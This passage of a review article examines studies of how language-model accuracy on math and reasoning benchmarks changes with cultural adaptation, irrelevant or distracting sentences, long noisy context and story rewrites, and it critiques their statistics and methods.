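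| Phi-3 Medium | 77 | 1.7 (Pakistan) | 6.3 (Solomon Islands) | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 3.5 (Solomon Islands) | 5.9 (Somalia) | 6 of 6 |

Averaged over the 14 models, the drop in accuracy ranged from 1.8 points for Haiti to about 2.5 for Pakistan and Somalia. The paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the questions that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. If the two versions were equally hard, about as many questions should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, solved 46 questions in the original but not in the Pakistani version, and 11 in the Pakistani version but not in the original.

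Of the 84 comparisons between a model's original score and its score for one country, 51 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about four. The six comparisons for each model aren't independent because they share one set of original answers, but 51 is still too many to attribute to chance.

However, requiring three correct answers makes the drops look larger. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time, independently on each run. It is right on all three runs 91.3% of the time (0.97³). If its accuracy per run falls to 96%, it is right on all three only 88.5% of the time, so a 1-point drop becomes a drop of almost 3 points. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real questions differ in difficulty, but these drops still aren't directly comparable with those in *MGSM-Pro*.

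Tomar and colleagues tested six open-weight models with five prompt styles. The table gives accuracy in percent for the style with one worked example and no instruction to think step by step.

| Model | US original | India | Africa | Japan | Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.8 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
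| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.0 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 64.1 | 61.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

Accuracy was lower on the adapted versions than on the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons. Using McNemar's test, Tomar and colleagues found that many of the drops for Llama 3.1 8B were statistically significant.

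Results for some of the other prompt styles are hard to trust. Gemma 2 9B scored 75.2% on the original questions with a worked example and 9.0% without one. Most of the failures without an example were probably unreadable answers rather than calculation errors.

The study's most striking result has a similar weakness. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped by an average of 13 points on the African questions, but the average drop is 5 points if one prompt style is excluded. With that style, the model scored 33.2% on the African questions and 73% to 74% on the other four adaptations.

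Tomar and colleagues also describe Gemma 3 27B as robust to cultural change, because its average over all five prompt styles was slightly higher on the African, Chinese and Japanese questions than on the originals. But its score on the originals fell from 94.1% to 85.0% when the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, while its scores on those three adaptations stayed near 91%. Gemma 3 lost between 2 and 8 points with the prompt in the table.

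### Is culture the cause?

A significant drop shows that the adapted questions were harder for a model, but it doesn't show why. The models may have seen the originals in training, which would make any new version harder. Neither study included a control group of questions with fresh American names.

The English results in *MGSM-Pro* are the nearest substitute. Changing only the names lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 points, compared with an average drop of 2.2 points across all the models and countries in Karim and colleagues' study. This is only a rough comparison because the two experiments used different models, questions and scoring rules. Still, the small difference makes a large effect of unfamiliar cultures unlikely.

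An example from Tomar and colleagues suggests the same thing. Jim watches television for 2 hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question asks for his total over 4 weeks. Mixtral correctly answered 36 hours. When the character was Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, it left out the "three times a week" and gave a wrong answer each time. Ken is a common name in the United States, so an unfamiliar name can't explain that failure. Mixtral may have memorized the original question, or it may have answered it correctly by chance.

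Some replacements also changed the problem. In one original question, Tom gives his wife an anniversary getaway, plane tickets cost $5,000 each, and the expected answer includes two tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, Mary gives "his tambu man (father-in-law)" a Christmas getaway. GPT-4o counted one ticket and got 10,400 instead of 15,400. Counting one ticket is reasonable here, because people usually go on an anniversary trip with their spouse, while a trip for a father-in-law could easily be for him alone. Karim and colleagues instead attribute such errors to the models' difficulty with non-Western family structures.

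Another question is how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. The Somali version keeps the sentence in English but replaces the animals with maroodi, shabeel and gorgor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a gorgor to be a giraffe and counted 68 legs instead of 48. The mistake was one of Somali vocabulary, which matters here because the solver has to know that a gorgor has two legs.

The script also introduced awkward wording. "$.1 per cubic foot" became "HTG .1 per cubic foot" (HTG is the Haitian gourde), and GPT-4o read the price as 1 gourde. Karim and colleagues suggest that the model's training data rarely included gourdes with decimals. The space before the decimal point may matter just as much, because it makes ".1" look like a full stop followed by a 1. A Moldovan version contains the sentence "Aleksandr work was to mow the lawn, which took her 4 hours", which is missing a possessive and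 has a pronoun that no longer matches the name.

Karim and colleagues also had a language model sort 18,887 errors by type. Misunderstood relationships made up 4.5% and mistakes with units or currency 4.0%. Most of the rest were errors of reasoning or calculation. Karim and colleagues conclude that cultural adaptation disrupts reasoning more broadly. However, the total includes errors on the original questions, and most of those on the adapted questions would have happened without any adaptation.

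The average drop of 2.2 points amounts to roughly 2,200 extra errors across all the models and countries. The relationship and currency categories contain about 1,600 errors. Some of these occurred on the original questions, but the two categories could still account for a large share of the extra errors.

Tomar and colleagues' questions may have a related problem. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to adapt currencies and units but leave the values alone. That is harmless if a problem mentions only dollars, but if it requires converting dollars to cents or feet to inches, replacing the units can change the answer or make the question meaningless. Annotators were supposed to catch such cases, but they may have missed some. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B both scored about 91% to 92% on the African versions under several prompts and lower on the Korean ones. A few percent of faulty questions could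 explain why two quite different models show the same pattern.

Mistral Saba, whose training data include text from the Middle East and South Asia, seems to be stable across all six countries. Its accuracy fell by only 0.3 points on the Pakistani questions, 0.3 on the Haitian questions and 0.8 on those for the Solomon Islands, and none of its drops was significant. Karim and colleagues see the Pakistani result as a benefit of training on text from the region, but it is weak evidence for that because Saba did about as well on questions from elsewhere.

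### Counting different kinds of things

It is hard to change only the content of a word problem, because a new relative or currency can change what the question means. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, used a much simpler task, asking models to count the items in a list. Each list contained only one kind of item: addresses, chemical names, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols such as emojis. Vertical bars separated the items, and no item appeared twice in a list.

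This task isolates the effect of content better than a word problem does. The correct answer depends only on the length of the list, so no fact about a city or a chemical can affect it. There is no story to misread, and the program generated new lists at random, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

The test used 20 lists for each kind of item at each of four lengths, and the longest lists had about 600 items. Ríos-García and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on the kind of item it counted best with its accuracy on the kind it counted worst. The gap was 41 points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

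With 80 lists per kind and accuracy near 50%, chance alone could typically produce a gap of up to about 14 points between the best and worst of six scores. The gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi could therefore be noise, but those for o3 and Claude are too large to be noise.

It is less clear that the meaning of the items causes the gaps. Chemical names are full of brackets, digits and hyphens and average 41 tokens each, while city names average about 3. Ríos-García and colleagues tried to rule out length by giving all the lists the same total number of tokens, and the gaps remained above 25 points for every model. But a list of cities then has about 12 times as many items as a list of chemicals, and lists with more items are harder to count, so this control introduces a new difference between the lists.

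Two other checks gave mixed results. Putting a tag around every item to make the boundaries obvious left the gaps for o3 and Claude almost unchanged but reduced DeepSeek's from 14 points to 2.5. Shuffling the tokens inside each item, which destroys most of its meaning, made little difference to the results when the prompt stated which character separated the items. This suggests that the models respond to the form of the items at least as much as to their meaning.

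In a smaller comparison, Ríos-García and colleagues tested items of the same kind against each other, using separate lists of names, cities, addresses and phone numbers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France, Germany, Japan and China. They found no consistent difference between countries or between men's and women's names. Replacing cities with chemicals can greatly change how well a model counts, but these results give no reason to expect the same from replacing one name with another, such as Emma with Amara.

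### Adding a country

The arithmetic experiments replace one detail with another, so they don't measure the effect of adding "in Kenya" to a question that named no country. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) added a country, though to a very different task. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

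Each language model read a description of a social situation and turned it into a formal model that listed the people involved, the actions open to them and the possible outcomes, with probabilities. Each of the 14 situations had an anonymous version and a version that named the country. The researchers compared the structure of each result with a reference and calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the result omits something in the reference or adds something extra.

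Naming the country lowered the average F1 for four of the five models, with the largest drop, 0.144, for Qwen. Scores on an automatic checklist of what each result should include and avoid barely changed, falling by at most 0.019. Neither score measures answer accuracy, because these situations have no single correct formal model.

The main weakness is that each model produced only one result per version. In a separate part of the study, Djaffal and colleagues gave the models the same descriptions of simple games three times. Qwen's F1 varied the most between these repeats, with an average standard deviation of 0.36. If its results for the social situations vary as much, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 14 results would be about 0.14, so Qwen's drop of 0.144 could easily be due to chance. This is only a rough guide because the scoring and temperature differed between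 the two parts, but the experiment would need several runs per version to show an effect of the country.

The country can also matter in these situations. In one of them, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to sit together, but a staff member says the venue prefers to seat them separately. Local customs and law could affect what happens if the robot follows either instruction, so a careful person might also list different outcomes after learning that the dinner is in Saudi Arabia.

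## Do irrelevant sentences lower accuracy?

In experiments from 2023 and 2024, one irrelevant sentence lowered most capable models' accuracy on school arithmetic by between 15 and 60 points. In a 2026 re-run, nearly all of this drop disappeared, even for one of the original models, when the test left out sentences that a careful reader might have used in the calculation. A sentence that clearly has no bearing on the answer now lowers a strong model's accuracy by between 0 and 4 points. Long irrelevant passages and many distractors lower it more.

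### The early experiments

Shi and colleagues built one of the first large tests, GSM-IC, by adding an irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. Varying the sentence's topic, names and numbers produced 58,052 versions, and the researchers tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, on 4,000 of them.

In one problem, Jeanne wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. She has 5 tickets, so she needs 5 + 4 + 4 − 5 = 8 more. The added sentence is about her neighbor, who rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. The irrelevant number happens to be the answer, so a model that copied it would get the problem right.

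With one worked example in the prompt, the model solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. Accuracy fell more the more closely the added sentence resembled the rest of the problem.

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy when it resembles the problem (%) | Accuracy when it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1 | 80.7 |
| Person (a character's relative or neighbor, or a stranger) | 68.3 | 76.6 |
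| Size of the number | 70.2 | 74.6 |

Even off-topic sentences, such as one giving somebody's shoe size, lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Some of that drop probably comes from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept a problem only if at least one of their prompting methods had solved it in its original wording, which raises the score on the originals, and they had no control group of reworded problems. The selection can't explain the gap of almost 18 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences, because both were added to the same original problems.

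Shi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counted a problem as solved only if the model answered it correctly with every irrelevant sentence they tried. The model solved only 6 of the 100 problems by this measure. Because each problem had about 40 versions, the measure exaggerates losses even more than the rule of Karim and colleagues, who required three correct answers.

The model usually solved the problems despite the added sentence. Telling it to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 88.1%, and at least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the versions.

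In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues reported even larger drops on GSM-NoOp, which takes questions from their templates and adds a statement that seems relevant but isn't. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Without the statement | With the statement | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
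| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models tend to turn statements into operations without understanding them, probably because similar statements in their training data required one.

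The published examples differ in how clearly the models were wrong. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so the answer 185 is hard to defend. Another problem asks what Liam should pay for school supplies at today's prices, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview made the plain mistake of taking 10% off and answered $261.90.

A third problem is less clear. Someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each. The question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The expected answer is $90 − $30 = $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $63 − $24 = $39. Because "if" makes the donation a condition of the question, a reader could think the comparison should include only the items the buyer keeps.

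### The 2026 re-run

An informal re-run in March 2026 tested whether this kind of ambiguity caused the drops in accuracy. It used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out, and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Including GPT-4o was a good choice because any change in its result can't come from a better model.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had released their basic questions but not the GSM-NoOp versions, so the re-run needed new distractors. It proceeded in four steps:

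1. It took 1,000 of the released questions, ten from each of the 100 templates.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one irrelevant statement with a number in it for each question, following the three published examples. Discarding malformed ones left 945.
3. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 separately labelled each statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant.
4. The main analysis kept only the statements that GPT-5.5 had labelled truly irrelevant. There were 117 of these, or 12.4%.

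The prompt contained eight worked examples, as in the original experiment, and the scoring program again took the last number in the reply as the answer.

Accuracy fell about as much on the unfiltered questions as it did in the original paper. On the 117 questions that passed the audit, it fell by 0 to 2 points, depending on the model, and none of these drops was statistically significant.

In one accepted distractor, a store gives 15% off purchases of 50 or more anchors. The customer in the problem is buying fewer, so the discount doesn't apply. A solver has to notice the 50-anchor minimum, but anyone who does will agree that the price stays the same.

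One rejected distractor, in a problem about basketball scores, states that officials later reviewed three of Qasim's baskets and confirmed them as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. The expected answer ignores this. But the only apparent purpose of a review is to correct the score, and if the original count included those baskets as 3-pointers, Qasim scored 3 points fewer. It is therefore reasonable for a model to subtract 3 points, as a scorekeeper would.

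Other rejected statements gave a second price for the same goods, or a second weight for the same bags, from an earlier month or season. These seem easier to dismiss as irrelevant. If the question asks about a purchase today, last month's sale price is no more relevant than last year's prices were in the problem about Liam. The auditor may therefore have been stricter than most people would be.

GPT-5.5 rejected almost seven in eight of Claude Opus's statements, even though the instructions had told Claude Opus to avoid ambiguous ones. Apparently it is difficult to write a statement that sounds relevant and contains a number but can clearly be ignored. A benchmark that generates distractors automatically and doesn't check them probably contains many faulty ones.

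### What the re-run can and cannot rule out

The re-run supports its main conclusion well for GPT-4o. If typical irrelevant statements lowered that model's accuracy by about 32 points, then 117 clearly irrelevant ones should have lowered it by far more than 2. There are several reasons to be cautious about drawing broader conclusions.

The most obvious limitation is that the GSM-NoOp data are missing, so nobody outside the original team can count the ambiguous statements or say how the team wrote and checked them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount on the unfiltered questions, which suggests that the new statements resemble the old ones, but two sets of distractors can cause the same drop for different reasons.

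A sample of 117 questions also can't exclude a small effect. Suppose adding a distractor changes whether the model's answer is correct on one question in twenty. The standard error of the drop is then about √(0.05/117), or 2.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points each way. A measured drop of 1 point would be compatible with a true drop of 5. Several questions can come from the same template, which makes the real uncertainty somewhat larger.

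The two auditors agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when two judges always agree. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the distractors and Claude Opus kept 36%. The weak agreement is less of a problem for the re-run than it appears, because kappa for the choice between keeping and rejecting could not have gone much above 0.4 with such different acceptance rates. If 0.32 refers to that choice, Opus also accepted nearly nine in ten of the distractors that GPT-5.5 kept. The auditors would then disagree mostly about how strict to be, not about which distractors are the clearest.

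The drops were also indistinguishable from zero under Opus's more lenient labels. Those labels cover about 340 questions, which narrows the interval to about ±2.4 points under the same assumption. But Opus wrote the distractors and was one of the models tested, so its labels were not independent.

A more serious problem is that both auditors were language models. If models share a tendency to subtract undersized fruit, an auditor would label the kiwi statement ambiguous and remove it. The audit would then leave only statements that don't mislead models, and the drop in accuracy would disappear even if people found the removed statements clear. Having people solve a sample of the rejected questions would show whether those questions are ambiguous. If almost everyone answered 190 to the kiwi question, it would belong in the test.

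An older result is also evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, at least for small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave two models eight worked examples from other GSM-NoOp questions, all of which ignored the added statement. A solver should be able to infer from these that the questions include facts that don't matter. Llama 3 8B did no better with the examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. In earlier work by Shi and colleagues, a single example of this kind raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

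Other evidence suggests that the remaining effect is small but real. In the nine-language test by Xu and colleagues, adding an irrelevant sentence to questions with new names lowered the stronger models' accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. These drops are well within the uncertainty of the re-run.

### Sentences chosen because they cause errors

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the claim that a remark about cats can make a reasoning model answer incorrectly. Its method, CatAttack, searches for text that makes a model fail. GPT-4o added phrases before or after a math problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve it, and a third model checked the answer. If DeepSeek V3 still got it right, GPT-4o revised the addition, up to 20 times.

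The search began with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve and found a successful attack on 574 of them. Of these, 114 also worked on DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The researchers then read the altered problems and found that only 60% were still consistent with the originals. From the attacks that survived, they chose three sentences that could follow any problem:

- a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings for future investments
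- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives"
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They tested these sentences on 225 problems from nine sources. The table shows how many times more often each model answered wrongly than on the unaltered problems. "Any of the three" counts a problem as a failure if at least one sentence led to a wrong answer.

| Model | Savings advice | Cat fact | "Around 175?" | Any of the three |
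|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The paper's abstract gives the cat fact as an example of a sentence that more than doubles the chance of an error. In these results, however, the cat fact made no difference to R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter.

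The absolute changes are also small. R1's error rate was 1.5% on the unaltered problems and 4.5% with the added sentences, a difference of 3 points. But the 4.5% counts a problem as an error if R1 failed with any of the three sentences, which gives it three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for one attempt, three independent attempts at the unaltered problem would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). Errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the rate expected from repeated attempts alone would be lower, but much of the threefold increase could come from counting this way.

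The most effective sentence for R1 was the question about 175, which isn't really irrelevant because it proposes an answer that a solver could take as a hint. In one geometry problem, R1 found a side length of 61. With the hint added, it reached a contradiction and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. This shows a weakness for suggested answers, which is different from being distracted by a stray fact.

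The most important caveat about these numbers is that Rajeev and colleagues chose the three sentences because they had caused errors, after rejecting hundreds of others that caused none or depended on a particular problem. The test on 225 problems is a fair measure of those three sentences, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a typical irrelevant sentence, which should be smaller. Even the cat fact, one of the three selected, had almost no effect.

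### Whole documents and conversations

Some of the largest reported drops in accuracy come from adding far more than a sentence. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) gave 13 models GSM8K questions with four kinds of addition: long irrelevant text (encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles), relevant background, an odd instruction such as adding a color before every adjective, and relevant background combined with an odd instruction. The table shows the average change in accuracy.

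| Addition | Average change (points) | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | −55.9 | −62.5 | −3.6 |
| Relevant background | −7.0 | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| Odd instruction | −8.5 | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Background and odd instruction | −12.9 | −1.8 | −1.8 |

The 55.9-point drop applies mostly to very long prompts. The documents filled up to 90% of the context window, the most text a model can process at once. With a 128,000-token window, that is around 115,000 tokens of documents after a question of perhaps 50 tokens. The prompt also introduced the documents as "some context you may find useful", which gave the model a reason to use them.

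About 30% of the replies to these prompts contained no answer, so many of the failures had nothing to do with arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B never gave an answer. When asked how many apps Travis had on his tablet, the model responded with facts about a military medal and the International Date Line. It seems to have summarized the documents instead of answering the question. By contrast, o1-preview missed only two more questions with the documents than without them. This condition excluded the three Claude models because of limits on their prompt length.

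The smaller drops are hard to interpret because each condition had only 56 questions, usually run once. One question equals 1.8 points, so each 3.6-point loss in the table is a difference of two questions. Chatziveroglou and colleagues also drew a new random sample of questions for each experiment, so difficulty varied between samples.

Another weakness of the relevant background was that each model wrote its own additions, so a weak model could fail because it had spoiled the question. In one example, Claire, who makes a three-egg omelet every morning, becomes a fitness enthusiast who wants a protein-rich breakfast. This detail is followed by advice to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks. The detail is incidental but the advice is helpful, so the average of −7.0 combines two kinds of addition that might have opposite effects.

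An odd instruction can even improve a model's answer. In one question, Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday, and 41 miles in total from Monday to Wednesday. One model answered that he walked 11 miles on Wednesday. When the prompt also told it to end every sentence with an exclamation mark, it wrote out its steps and got the correct answer, 13. Chatziveroglou and colleagues noticed several models doing this without being told to reason step by step.

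*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on harder questions with smaller additions. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, presents each question in four ways: alone, with a random document, with a random conversation from someone else's chat history, or with a hard distractor that a language model wrote for that question. A filter removed distractors that might have helped answer the question.

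Their headline drops of 9% to about 80% are relative changes in a harmonic mean over 11 tasks, several of which don't test reasoning. A harmonic mean depends heavily on its lowest value. The largest drop, 80.6%, was for a small DeepSeek model whose score on a customer service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With one score of 0.8, the harmonic mean of 11 scores can't exceed 8.8, however high the other ten are. The same model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell only from 30.0 to 27.4.

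The separate results for the three reasoning tasks are more useful. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and BBEH-Mini is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores are percentages.

| Model and task | Question alone | Random document | Random conversation | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
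| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBEH-Mini | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek R1, AIME 2025 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek R1, BBEH-Mini | 55.3 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, BBEH-Mini | 53.0 | 43.6 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

A random document or conversation lowered the scores of these three models by 3 to 12 points. The competition has only 30 problems, so a drop of 6 points on it is about two problems. But all 18 changes were drops, which would be surprising if unrelated text had no effect. The changes aren't fully independent, since each model's results on a task share one baseline.

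These drops are larger than the 0 to 2 points in the re-run, even though the added text was unrelated to the question. Length is one likely reason, because a document or conversation is much longer than one statement. The questions are also harder, so the models had less room for error. Neither experiment separates these explanations, and NoisyBench has no condition with filler of the same length.

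On AIME, the hard distractors lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy by 3 points and DeepSeek R1's by almost 35. All three models lost between 15 and 35 points on BBEH-Mini. The filter that Lee and colleagues describe checked whether the added text helped unintentionally, not whether a careful reader would use it. Some of the large drops could therefore have the same cause as those on GSM-NoOp.

### Many distractors in one problem

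Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors while keeping the solution the same. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others. A program finds the path that leads to the answer and then attaches distractors, which are quantities off that path.

In a simple problem, Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets Science Park has, and the answer is 4. A distractor might be that Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T Supermarkets. This is clearly irrelevant because the answer doesn't depend on Engineering Campus, so the kind of ambiguity found in GSM-NoOp is hardly possible here.

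Yang and colleagues gave six models problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 steps, with 100 problems in each condition. On five-step problems, xAI's Grok-3-Beta wrote a fully correct solution 43% of the time with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 26% to 2%.

These figures are for step accuracy, which requires every line of the solution to be right. A solution also fails if it calculates a quantity the answer doesn't need, even when the final answer is correct. Final-answer accuracy fell too but stayed relatively high, so the step figures exaggerate the harm for someone who only wants the answer.

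The experiment also had no condition without distractors, so it can't show how much adding the first one lowers accuracy. Fifteen distractors change the task, because the solver has to find a handful of useful statements among about twenty that all concern supermarkets on campuses. A person would find that harder too.

Distractors lowered accuracy more on problems with more steps. Yang and colleagues describe this with a power law, in which the error rate is proportional to the number of distractors raised to an exponent. For Grok, the exponent rises from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. The direction of this trend is more trustworthy than the formula, because the five-step exponent doesn't match the step accuracies. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, between one distractor and fifteen, but Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of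 1.4.

Chatziveroglou and colleagues, by contrast, found that accuracy dropped about as much on problems with short solutions as on those with long ones. The two results may be compatible, because a longer solution has more steps at which a model could use a related quantity by mistake, but a page about a military medal contains nothing it could confuse with the problem at any step.

Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems each and tested them on problems of up to 15 steps. The copy trained without distractors had a step accuracy of 82.0% on clean problems and 35.9% on problems with distractors. The copy trained with many distractors scored 82.3% and 78.0%. Training with distractors therefore reduced the loss from 46 points to about 4 without lowering accuracy on clean problems. A model trained only on problems in which every fact matters learns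 to use every fact, and different training can change this without a larger model.

### What to expect from each kind of sentence

A single unrelated sentence, such as a fact about cats, has little or no effect on the average accuracy of a strong reasoning model. Off-topic sentences in GSM-IC did lower accuracy by 14 points, but in a model from the GPT-3 family. A whole unrelated document could plausibly lower accuracy by several points on hard questions, even for models released in 2025.

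Adding a plausible but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a discount that doesn't apply, probably lowers a strong model's accuracy by 0 to 4 points. Ordinary rewording can change accuracy almost as much, so researchers can attribute a drop of this size to the irrelevant sentence only if they also test a version with a neutral sentence in the same place. Accuracy can fall much more for small models, or when a problem contains many irrelevant sentences about similar things.

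An **ambiguous sentence** can lower measured accuracy by 30 points or more, but the score then depends on which interpretation the benchmark's author had in mind. If most of the wrong answers are exactly what the added fact would produce, such as 185 kiwis or $39 of bread, the model is using the fact consistently and its arithmetic is sound. Whether using the fact is a mistake depends on what the sentence means, and people who haven't seen the expected answer can judge that best.

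## Do a realistic story or fuller instructions help or hurt?

In a 2026 test on competition mathematics, rewriting abstract problems as realistic stories lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average. Some of that drop probably comes from stories that don't quite match the original problem. Fuller instructions can raise accuracy by more than 30 points, but mainly when the short instructions leave the task undefined.

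### Competition problems told as stories

*From Abstract to Contextual* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextMATH, a benchmark built from the competition problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder part of MATH-500.

There are two kinds of story. The plain story gives every number, variable and operation a real-world counterpart and avoids mathematical terms and symbols. The second kind, which exists only for AIME, also hides some of the conditions in small sub-problems. For example, the story might state that the indicator lights on a panel form exactly 300 different pairs, so the solver has to work out that there are 25 lights, because 25 × 24 / 2 = 300. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote and revised the stories, and three people with backgrounds in competitive mathematics reviewed them.

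The table shows accuracy in percent for seven of the 61 models.

| Model | AIME 2024 original | Plain story | With sub-problems | AIME 2025 original | Plain story | With sub-problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
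| Qwen 3 32B | 81.2 | 67.9 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.4 | 52.5 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron 1.5B | 62.5 | 34.2 | 14.6 | 50.4 | 21.2 | 11.2 |

The plain stories lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points for both the 46 open models and the 15 proprietary ones. For the stories with sub-problems, Cao and colleagues report average drops of 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones.

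The 34-point figure appears to be inflated. It matches the result of comparing the AIME sub-problem stories with all the original problems, including those from MATH-500, which are easier and have no sub-problem version. On the AIME problems alone, the drop for open models averages about 22 points across the individual results, close to the 20-point drop for proprietary models.

The results for individual proprietary models are noisy, because each model answered each problem once and one problem in a set of 30 is worth 3.3 points. GPT-5's loss on the plain AIME 2024 stories, for example, is two problems. The average over many models is more reliable, and two other sets of stories for the same problems gave similar results.

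### Did the stories stay equally difficult?

In one AIME 2025 problem, the solver counts the ordered triples (a, b, c) of positive whole numbers up to 3⁶ for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷, then gives the remainder when that count is divided by 1,000. There are 885,735 such triples, so the answer is 735.

In the plain story, the three numbers become the outputs of components in an energy system. The limit of 3⁶ is written as 729, and 3⁷ is written as 2,187. The key to counting the triples is that both are powers of 3. This is obvious in the original, but a solver who reads the story has to notice it first.

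In the version with sub-problems, three drones each travel a whole number of steps. The step threshold is a power of 3, and the story allows 250 steps but not 2,000, so the threshold must be 729. A combined energy of 1,458 (2 × 3⁶) fails to synchronize the drones and 8,748 (4 × 3⁷) succeeds, so the energy must be a multiple of 3⁷.

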